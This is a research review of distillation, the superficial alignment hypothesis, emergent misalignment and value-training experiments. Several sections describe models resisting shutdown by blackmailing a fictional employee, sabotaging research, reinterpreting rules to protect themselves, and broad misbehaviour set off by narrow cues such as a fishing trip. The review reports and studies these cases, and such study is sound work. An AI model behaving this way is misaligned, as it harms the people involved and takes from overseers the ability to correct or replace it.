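Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied DAgger to two small coding agents. At each turn, either the student or a stronger teacher model acted, and the teacher acted less often as training went on. At every turn, the teacher also supplied the action it would have taken, so the student saw how to continue after its own errors. The student with 4 billion weights resolved 27.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, and the one with 8 billion resolved 29.8%. These scores were 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points higher than with the best alternative method. But that alternative also trained students on their own attempts, so these margins don't measure how much better DAgger is than copying finished work.

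Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, trained three small models on records of a stronger model at work, with mixed results. In an online shopping task, the stronger model succeeded 53.1% of the time. The small models' success rates fell from between 24.3% and 43.1% before training to between 15.0% and 19.1% afterward. The trained models kept searching for new items until they ran out of turns. In customer service for an airline and a shop, however, copying the same stronger model improved all three.

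Zeng and colleagues also tested whether models learn more from corrections when the corrections come with explanations. Four student models attempted the tasks, and the stronger model marked each wrong action, explained what was wrong with it and gave the right one. (The largest student was the same model as its critic.) Training on both explanations and corrected actions beat training on corrected actions alone in all eight combinations of student and task, by 1.4 to 27.3 percentage points, with an average of 8.4. In another comparison, students trained to produce only the explanation did better in all eight cases than students trained to produce only the corrected action.

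The explanations were useful partly because the critic had seen reference answers and grading criteria that the students had not. Without this information, the success of the three smaller students fell by an average of 7.5 points. A stated reason can rule out a rival rule only if whoever gives it knows the real one. The test tasks were also new examples of the same kinds of work, so the students could have learned better routines for shopping and customer service without learning a principle that would carry over to a different job.

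## Training experiments on copying expert output

Zeng and colleagues trained small models on a stronger model's work at one job at a time. Earlier researchers had tried to copy a strong model's behaviour as a whole. In 2023, after several groups had reported that such copies nearly matched the original, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, 2024). The training data came from about 50,000 conversations users had shared online, 27,000 answers in a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on public servers. The largest training run used 150 million tokens.

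About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They judged about 70% of the best copy's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

The results were very different on tests with definite answers. On exam questions, factual questions, programming and school mathematics, the copies did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers didn't help.

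Narrower copying worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, and trained other copies on those alone. These are the scores on that test:

| Training on ChatGPT's output | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Answers on all subjects | 10 | 15 |
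| Answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31.

The copies trained on all subjects picked up ChatGPT's style almost completely. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original 13-billion-parameter model also used a list 13% of the time, and its copy did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself, answering a second time, used one 83% of the time. One question asked how actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning improve on an older method, REINFORCE. Like ChatGPT, the copy wrote an overview, a numbered list and a summary. But it wrongly stated that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action. A critic is a component that estimates how much reward to expect, and standard REINFORCE has none.

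A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject can see that an answer is formatted as a list but can't spot a mistake in it. Gudibande and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge, and its ratings showed the same trends as the crowd workers' ratings, so replacing people with a model did not solve the problem.

This is good evidence that a model can copy the look of expertise without its substance. However, some of what the copies lacked was factual knowledge rather than discipline. Even a model that generalizes well can't learn the year a particular bridge opened from ChatGPT's cooking advice. The flat scores in programming and mathematics are more relevant, because a method learned on one problem can help with another.

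### Copying written reasoning

Distillation, which means training a "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher", has since achieved much more than those early copies suggested. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to train R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. It then fine-tuned smaller models on R1's output, using about 800,000 selected samples for the students based on Qwen models, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

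*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to the same starting model, and the resulting model scored 47.0%, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In this comparison, copying a strong reasoner worked better than reinforcement learning on the smaller model.

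The students also seem to have learned more than a new format. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared the student with 7 billion weights to the model it started from, giving both many attempts at each problem. The student could solve problems that the starting model could not, which the researchers attribute to new reasoning patterns learned from R1. Reinforcement learning did not expand the range of problems the model could solve.

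These results conflict less with the 2023 study than they seem to. DeepSeek's students learned from a large amount of material concentrated on reasoning, which is closer to the narrow copying that had already worked. They also started from better models, and their training material included the steps as well as the answers. Quantity seems to matter most on hard problems. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student with a similar model trained on a small, carefully chosen set of reasoning examples. DeepSeek's student scored 91.4% on a standard set of mathematics problems and the other model scored 87.0%, but on the AIME they scored 83.3% and 36.7%.

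*Beyond Imitation* (2026) notes that small models can struggle to learn from a stronger model's reasoning even when it is correct. Expert solutions can also be hard to learn from because they skip steps, and *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method in which a model fills in those steps before training. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that the benefits of a stronger teacher can outweigh the mismatch between teacher and student, but recommends checking that the student has improved at all.

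*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues in general terms that a student model may match its teacher's main score and still have lost something else, such as an ability that nobody tested. The equivalent in code would be a student that passes as many functional tests as its teacher but omits the teacher's length checks.

AI companies consider copying worthwhile. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek and two other laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

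### The superficial alignment hypothesis

If the early copies learned a style but no new abilities, their abilities must have come from elsewhere. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means training a model to be a useful assistant. If the hypothesis is right, a small number of examples should be enough for this training.

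"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on just 1,000 prompts and responses. The prompts were varied, but the responses shared a uniform style. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers judged the model's response to be at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, the figure was 65%.

Crowd workers' preferences are weak evidence on this question because style sways them easily. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 responses themselves and found that 44 did what the prompt asked. They also examined responses to 20 requests unlike any in the training set, seven of which came from the first 50, and found that 16 did what the prompt asked.

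The safety results were less encouraging. Thirteen of the 1,000 training examples showed the assistant rejecting all or part of a harmful request and explaining why. The trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it failed more often when the intent was implicit. An openly harmful request looks like the ones in the examples, but to refuse a disguised one, the model has to work out what the person could do with the answer. Thirteen examples were apparently too few to teach it to do that reliably.

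Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is restyling. Most of a language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, h. A final grid of weights, W, then converts that list into a score for every possible next token:

scores = Wh

Chen and colleagues took Llama 2 and changed only W, training it to match the predictions of Llama 2 Chat, the version made to be an assistant. The earlier layers stayed as they were, so the model processed any given text exactly as before and could only choose different words in response. The table shows how much of the assistant's behaviour this reproduced:

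| | Llama 2 | Only W changed | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 7 billion weights | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| School mathematics, 13 billion | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Truthful and informative answers, 7 billion | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Truthful and informative answers, 13 billion | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests, 7 billion | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests, 13 billion | 80% | 0% | 0% |

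Restyling alone stopped the unsafe answers, but the test used only plainly harmful requests, so it doesn't show what would happen with disguised ones. In mathematics, restyling produced only 53% to 62% of the improvement. In truthfulness, it closed nearly the whole gap for the smaller model and two thirds of it for the larger one. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely superficial but also involves a deeper ability to reason and use context.

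One of the paper's examples makes the boundary look less clear. A customer buys 3 dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. Llama 2 added the three per-dozen prices and answered $203. The restyled model correctly calculated the subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894 instead of $694. Llama 2 Chat gave the correct total.

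Chen and colleagues cite the faulty addition as a sign of what restyling can't provide. But the restyled model had already corrected the more serious mistake by multiplying each price by the number of dozens, which is the principle behind the problem. Beginning with "To find the total cost" probably steered the model towards a method it already had. A change of style can therefore bring out an existing ability, so an improvement made by changing only W is not necessarily superficial.

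### Measuring the hypothesis by the length of a program

A more recent paper avoids having to define style at all. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that performs it to a given standard. The program may also have access to a model:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given a model with weights θ

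The program has to contain whatever adapts the model to the task, such as a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, but it need not contain the model itself. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three open models on school mathematics, English-to-French translation, and following instructions. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. Adapting the largest model, Olmo3-32B, with a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised its mathematics score to 72.2%. A program of similar length raised the smaller Olmo3-7B's translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one.

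The best possible results required much larger programs. SmolLM3, the smallest of the three models, reached its highest mathematics score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. For the version that its developers had trained further, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) hardly improved the score. On this account, later training makes abilities from pretraining much easier to reach. But the further training had included practice problems from the same mathematics test, which may explain part of the effect.

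The new definition addresses some criticisms of the hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues and, separately, Lambert had pointed out that models often keep improving as they train on more examples, which seems odd if they had the ability from the start. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that how much a model must learn depends on the target score, so a few hundred bytes may be enough for 72%, while a much higher score could require far more. In response to Chen and colleagues, they argue that superficial knowledge need not be limited to what a change in W can express. They tried that method on Olmo3-7B, and the programs it produced were neither short nor accurate, so its failure in mathematics is weak evidence of how much a model must learn.

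Nobody can compute the shortest program for a task, so each of their measurements shows only that a program of that length is enough. They also could not measure how long a program would have to be without any model, which the comparison requires.

A greater difficulty for the question of style and discipline is that a short program isn't necessarily superficial. For example, 65 bytes are enough to state the principle "Check any length that an outsider can choose before copying data." A guide to laying out code could easily be a thousand times longer. The finding that a model needs little new information therefore doesn't show whether that information concerns format or the reasons behind good work. If pretraining has already taught a model the principle, a few bytes might be enough to make it apply the principle everywhere, or only where a familiar cue appears, and an average score on ordinary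 problems can't distinguish these two outcomes.

### Reasoning length and human response times

Long reasoning can also be a matter of style, since a student model might learn to write at length like an expert without learning which problems need it. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this on R1 and six of its students in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*. The first Chinese idiom in the title describes a person who copies another town's way of walking and forgets their own, and the second describes a student who surpasses the teacher.

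Earlier work by de Varda and colleagues had found that reasoning models write more on problems that take people longer. Hu and colleagues used problems from that work, which covered arithmetic, formal logic, relations between things and everyday judgements about causes. For each model, they calculated the correlation between the length of its reasoning and people's response times, using the logarithms of both. They also tested six models from the same families that had not trained on R1's reasoning. The accuracy figures here are averages over the tasks:

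| | Correlation with human response times | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| Six students | 0.34 | 90.0% |
| Six comparison models | 0.53 | 85.7% |

The students' effort matched people's effort less closely than the comparison models' did. Hu and colleagues conclude that the students had copied the form of reasoning but lost its function. They suggest this is because reinforcement learning keeps long reasoning only where it leads to correct answers, while copying weights every token equally, whether filler or a crucial step.

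However, the students also became more accurate. The smallest one solved 81.2% of the syllogisms (short arguments from two premises), while its comparison model solved 50.0%. Such a large gain suggests that the students' reasoning was more than an empty imitation.

Hu and colleagues didn't always compare the students with the models they started from. The comparison models had already been trained to follow instructions, but *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* notes that the student with 7 billion weights, for example, started from plain Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The difference in correlation therefore doesn't show that copying R1 destroyed something the students once had.

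Hu and colleagues also argue that the students simply stretch their reasoning by a factor of about 2.44, however hard the problem is. Their own correlations contradict this. If a student wrote 2.44 times as much as its comparison model on every problem, then

log(2.44 × length) = log 2.44 + log(length)

Adding the same number to every value leaves a correlation unchanged, so the students' correlation would also have been 0.53. The factor of 2.44 comes from dividing each model's average length by its accuracy and comparing the results, so it describes a general loss of efficiency, not what happens on each problem.

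Matching human effort is a doubtful measure of understanding. People's response times depend on how fast they read and how much they can hold in mind, and a model has different limits. A pocket calculator takes about as long to add 7 + 5 as 7,468 + 5,937, and it gets both right. Even among people, taking longer can indicate either more or less expertise. In Chi and colleagues' first sorting task, the physicists took longer than the novices. In an exchange of letters in 2026, Vankov and colleagues disputed whether the length of a model's reasoning reflects real computation, and de Varda and colleagues replied that it tracks known kinds of difficulty.

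Comparing the students with R1 itself gives better evidence. Their average response length was close to R1's, but the correlation between their lengths and R1's across problems was only 0.32. For the comparison models it was 0.39, a difference that could be due to chance. So the students had learned roughly how much R1 writes, but not when it writes more. This fits the observation in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) that students can pick up long and unnecessary reasoning from their teachers. But a small model finds different problems hard, so matching R1's length on each problem might not be best for it.

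### Models trained on insecure code

A model can learn more from examples than its trainers intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying that it is insecure. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, though none of this was in the training data. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

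Misalignment appeared in a minority of answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate as 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected and 6% on 48 they had fixed in advance.

The original tests found no broad misbehaviour after training on either of two comparison datasets. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it gave the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues proposed that the model had inferred why an assistant would write such code. An assistant that hides flaws in its work probably has bad intentions, but it needn't have them to write flawed examples for a teacher.

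If so, the model had inferred a motive that no example stated, and demonstrations alone cannot guarantee that kind of inference. Nadaf calls this the inference account. The alternative is that training changes weights that many behaviours share, so the wider misbehaviour is only a side effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues for something closer to this second view, that narrow training wears away a model's earlier safety training.

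Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, identical responses after describing the speaker as either reckless or careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences followed much the same pattern across four unrelated subjects, including code, and this pattern was mostly distinct from the one for writing style. Blocking the pattern throughout a harmful fine-tune cut broad misbehaviour from 27.7% of answers to zero, whereas blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misbehaviour in up to 45.4% of answers. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes similar work by Wang and colleagues, who found internal features of a "misaligned persona" that predict and control the effect.

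These experiments suggest that the model already represented a kind of reckless character and that training on bad examples made it act more like that character. But blocking the pattern also prevented the model from learning the narrow task, so the pattern may do more than represent character. The educational version of the code also did not reduce misalignment in this model. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The first step of training pushed the model slightly harder towards misbehaviour when the code had no stated educational purpose, but Nadaf could not detect that difference in the model's later answers.

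Larger models show the effect more reliably. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models by training each on secure and insecure code. Only two became consistently more misaligned after training on insecure code, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Three others became more misaligned in one of two runs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four of the large models it tested, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5. Perhaps a model needs a certain amount of ability to draw the inference, but a side effect of training could also grow with size.

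In most of the affected runs, the models had nearly finished learning to write insecure code before the wider misbehaviour appeared. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, had learned 93% of the task after 8 of 40 training steps, with no measurable loss of alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that stopping training early usually avoids the wider misbehaviour. A model can therefore learn to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned.

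### Broad misbehaviour with narrow triggers

The educational data used as a comparison in the original study can also cause misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on this data and found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they rephrased the questions to resemble the training requests, by mentioning class materials and legitimate purposes, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. The rate for GPT-4o was much lower, at 0.3%.

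Diluting the insecure code with helpful conversations had a similar result. When 90% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming less than 0.4% of the time. When the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text, the rate was 25.0%.

In the clearest case, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, where every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was safe. When fish recipes made up a fifth of the set, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user wrote about being bored on a fishing trip, rather than a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

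The behaviour had spread well beyond poisoned food, but a word or setting that happened to accompany the bad examples triggered it. Disciplined good conduct would have to hold whether or not such a cue was present. Standard tests would have missed the problem because they don't contain the cue.

Later training on good examples reduced the misbehaviour but did not quite remove it. A GPT-4o model was trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Afterwards, about 0.1% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, as were 0.4% of its answers to questions with the Python instruction.

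### Whose traces a copy carries

A model's answers may also carry information about their source that remains when their style changes. To test this, researchers had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash imitate one another, given either the name of the model to imitate or three unlabelled examples. They removed any mention of who had written the answers, then trained three open models on sets of 1,000 answers, covering 36 combinations of writer, imitated model, imitation method and trained model.

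The students learned the imitated style. A classifier that could tell the three writers apart with 82% accuracy rated the students' writing as closer to the imitated model, by an average of about 11 percentage points. But when the researchers asked the students which model they were, their answers did not match the imitated style. Students of a Gemini model posing as ChatGPT, for instance, were on average no more likely to claim to be a GPT model than students of Gemini writing normally. Across all 36 combinations, this difference was 0.3 percentage points. The students claimed to belong to the actual writer's family about 18 points more often than students trained on answers written by people.

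Part of that 18-point difference arose because training on human answers made some students less likely to name any AI model they had previously claimed to be. Contrary to the averages, DeepSeek-V3.1 tended to follow the imitated model when Gemini was the writer. Nobody has identified what the students were responding to. It could be a habit of thought that a model keeps when it poses as another, or a finer detail of wording that the classifier missed, which would still be a surface feature.

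## Experiments on teaching values by example and by explanation

Developers want language models to be honest, respect people's privacy and accept correction. These norms raise the same problem as memory safety, because examples of good conduct are consistent with many different values. Developers can try to specify which values they mean by writing a constitution, or model specification, which explains how the model should behave and why. In May 2026, two groups connected with Anthropic published experiments on whether teaching a model the reasons for its norms makes good conduct carry over to unfamiliar situations.

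Both groups measured models' behavior with simulations like those in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study of models acting as agents in fictional companies. In one simulation, the model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the messages that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose the affair, or it can handle the email and accept the company's decision. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4, sometimes chose blackmail.

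### Refusals with and without reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that Claude 4 behaved this way because nearly all of its safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. In an unfamiliar role, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave, much of it probably from science fiction. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a test about sabotaging cancer research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its good conduct depended partly on a surface feature.

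The researchers tried the obvious remedy, which was to train the model on examples of good conduct. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical shortcut to it, such as sabotaging a rival system. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the shortcut and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Misconduct was then measured in three tests where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Although the training examples were very similar to these tests, the average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

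The researchers then generated new responses with an extra instruction. In the best version, they instructed the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly within established rules and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training, so the training data contained only the scenarios and responses. The AI refused the shortcut in both sets, but it discussed the ethics of refusing more often in the new set.

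| Training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The comparison supports this, but it doesn't fully separate the two. In one response generated without the instruction, the AI also gives a reason, refusing sabotage because it "would compromise my integrity". The instruction also asked for more than reasons. In a response written under it, the AI decides to document the problem openly and raise it through proper channels, which is a different action as well as a better explanation. Some of the improvement from 15% to 3% may therefore come from better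 conduct in the examples. The size of the sets doesn't explain the improvement, because the researchers got similar results when they cut each set to 8,000 transcripts.

The most surprising result is in the last row of the table, where 3 million tokens of conversations had as much effect as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. In these conversations, the user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Nobody threatens to shut an AI down, and the model has no tools. In one example, a security architect for a power grid works under a rule that staff must approve any defensive measure that could affect more than 10% of the network's capacity. The rule was adopted after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and attackers now exploit the delay it causes. The architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to pick a number and instead recommends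 finding out why the earlier failure happened, letting the system act alone only where the action is easy to reverse, and looking for ways to speed up the approvals.

Nearly all of the reduction in misconduct depended on the quality of the advice. Claude was instructed to follow the constitution when drafting each answer, and another copy of Claude then rewrote the answer with the relevant section of the constitution provided. Without the rewriting, misconduct was 19%, barely lower than with no training. So training on thoughtful conversations about dilemmas is not enough by itself. The rewriting may have given the answers better reasons or made their careful manner more consistent, but this experiment doesn't show which.

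### Practising for the test

A low score on the blackmail test was a poor predictor of conduct elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated assessment of misconduct, kept separate from the training. The models trained on test-like scenarios did not improve on this assessment. The model trained on advice had the best overall score of those compared.

The reason is the same one that made the length checks ambiguous, which is that different rules can produce the same behavior. An AI that refuses to sabotage its rival in 10,000 office scenarios might be following the rule "do not use unethical means to reach a goal" or the rule "when the emails offer a way to harm whoever is replacing you, decline". An AI following either rule would pass any test written to the same plan as the training scenarios.

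Such training also makes the test less informative. A developer cannot test every situation, so it tests a few and hopes the rest are similar. Training aimed at those few improves the score whether or not the model behaves better elsewhere, so the developer loses a warning sign and may not have removed the danger. Anthropic trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on these scenarios. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the scenarios. The two models differ in other ways too, so this training may not explain the whole difference.

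The held-out result also limits what we can conclude from the 3% figure. The larger practice set in the broader assessment, with about 85 million tokens, appears to be the one with ethical reasoning that had cut misconduct to 1%. If so, adding reasons to a narrow range of situations did not make good conduct carry over to other situations, and the change of situation in the advice set mattered as much as its reasoning. The advice also depended partly on the test, because the first step in producing it was to give Claude a summary of the problem (a model willing to take extreme action in its own interests) and ask for relevant principles from the constitution.

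### The same cheeses and two different values

In the second study, *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) examined whether reading an explanation first could determine which principle a model learns from examples that fit more than one. Li and Wichers were in Anthropic's fellowship programme for outside researchers, and Kutasov was one of their advisers.

Two copies of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, were fine-tuned on identical chats in which the assistant states its taste in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. That preference could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or only a taste in cheese. The chats included no choice that would separate the first two values, such as one between a cheap imported bicycle and an expensive American one.

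Before the chats, each copy had trained on a different collection of synthetic documents. One collection discussed a specification that explained the cheese preferences by affordability, and the other a specification that explained them by attachment to America. When the researchers later asked about other subjects, the first model consistently preferred the more affordable items in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both results held over four training runs. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese chats showed less of the intended value, so the example chats also contributed.

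According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter*, a press account of the study, the documents had to present the behaviour explicitly as a consequence of the value; mentioning the two together was not enough.

The two models differed only in the documents they were given, so this is very good evidence that an explanation can determine which principle a model learns when more than one fits the examples. It is weaker evidence about hard cases. The documents stated the principle outright, so neither model had to infer it, and a preference for affordable furniture never conflicts with the model's other goals.

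### Documents before demonstrations

Li and colleagues also studied a harder case, in which the email agent learns it will be replaced and could leak company data or endanger an employee to save itself. They wrote a specification about self-preservation that explains how fear of termination can distort judgement, and why a model that knows only part of the situation should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. The specification also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two open models with 32 billion weights on documents about the specification, then on short conversations in which an assistant follows it.

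The comparison method, based on OpenAI's deliberative alignment, trained the model on conversations that included the assistant's written reasoning about the specification, without first training it on documents.

| Misconduct | Before | Demonstrations with written reasoning | Documents, then demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone came close to these results. The conversations were also quite different from the test, in which the model uses tools, comes across the temptation by itself and must accept its own replacement to behave well. But the specification was about that temptation, so the models faced a familiar moral problem in a new setting. The result doesn't show that they would resist a different temptation, such as a chance to flatter a customer into a bad purchase.

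Unlike the models in the cheese experiment, these models had also learned to be assistants before they read the documents. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Model Spec Midtraining*, a reader argued that the order could matter a great deal, because a model that already has some idea of what it is might take the documents as a description of what its developers want to see, and play along. One of the researchers replied that they normally use the documents first, and had changed the order here to test whether the method works on finished models. The researcher added that a capable model might later work out that the documents were synthetic even if it had read them first.

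### Detailed rules and more demonstrations

Li and colleagues found that explaining rules and breaking them into specific subrules both led to less misconduct than giving the rules alone. They wrote three specifications around the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and the third broke each rule into many specific subrules. The two longer specifications were the same length, and all three produced the same amount of training data.

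The reasons had a clearer advantage against one particular fault, which the researchers call policy misuse. A model trained on bare rules would sometimes reinterpret a rule to justify harm. The Decoder gives an example in which the model treats its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action that a rule was meant to prevent. The table shows how often the fault occurred:

| Policy misuse | Bare rules | Rules with subrules | Rules with reasons |
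|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3 | 6% | 2% | 0% |

The fault resembles SafeCoder's when it checked the wrong property of a header. The model follows the wording of a real rule but misses its purpose. Giving the reason for a rule helps because it excludes interpretations that the wording allows. A subrule can also exclude a bad interpretation, but its author has to think of that interpretation first.

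More demonstrations also closed the gap. Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. The documents always helped. Qwen3 models trained on them needed about a tenth as many demonstrations to do equally well when the demonstrations included written reasoning, or a sixtieth as many when they didn't. These ratios don't count the documents themselves. With enough demonstrations that included written reasoning, though, Qwen3 came close to zero misconduct with or without the documents. The researchers ran this comparison only once, and the test can't show which method is better when both approach zero.

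This result fits the theory of learning from examples better than it may seem. Written reasoning in a demonstration is already an explanation, so the experiment compares two ways of giving reasons. Because the test contained only one kind of temptation, nobody knows whether the model trained on 80,000 demonstrations learned the principle or whether its demonstrations simply covered that temptation thoroughly.

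### Attempts at other laboratories

Kutasov and colleagues mainly used models whose weights Anthropic does not release, so outsiders can't repeat their comparisons exactly. The second study used open models, and its code and data are public. The two studies share several contributors, so they are not independent.

The closest work to a replication is Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, an informal account of adapting both methods to Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers listed good traits, then trained the model first on documents describing a Gemini with those traits and then on conversations demonstrating them. They tested it on new kinds of situations, including the agentic misalignment scenarios and a simulated therapy client with delusions. Training on the conversations improved results on all the tests of conduct, by mild to significant amounts.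 Training on the documents improved results on most of them, but only after many weeks of failed attempts, which often damaged the model's general abilities.

The researchers also produced a clear example of a model learning a norm without the discipline behind it. They wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they wrote examples in which it did. Each example was reasonable, but nearly all the requests were unclear, and the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when someone asked "What is 1+1?". If X is true in nearly all the examples meant to teach "if X, then Y", the model learns to do Y always. Google DeepMind suspects that its better documents worked partly because they explained when not to follow a trait and how to trade one trait off against another, though it did not test this separately.

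The model also copied the style of the example answers, many of which opened by validating the user's feelings. When the researchers removed those examples and trained again, the share of the model's answers that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%. They had expected the habit to make the model more willing to endorse a client's delusions, but removing the examples did not change that willingness, so style and conduct were separate, at least in this case.

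OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reported a mostly negative result for a related method. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that face a choice and behave well, and another copy on documents about AIs that behave badly. The first copy did better than the second on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. The two were about equal in most chat tests, and in agent tests neither differed from a model trained without such documents. One exception was a blackmail scenario, on which the copy trained on documents about good AIs did better.

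The stories in those documents included the AI's reason for avoiding the worse choice, so explanations alone are evidently not always enough. Two differences from Anthropic's work may explain the result. First, OpenAI did not follow the documents with demonstrations of good conduct, and documents alone had not been enough for Qwen either. Second, OpenAI's later reinforcement learning covered mathematics, code and similar subjects but included no safety training. When Kutasov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a small Claude model trained on documents about the constitution, the benefits lasted, but they had chosen exercises that reward harmless conduct.

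None of this work repeats the central comparison between refusals with and without reasons, or the finding that a little advice can replace a lot of practice. Both results come from one company's models and tests.

### The style of ethical reasoning

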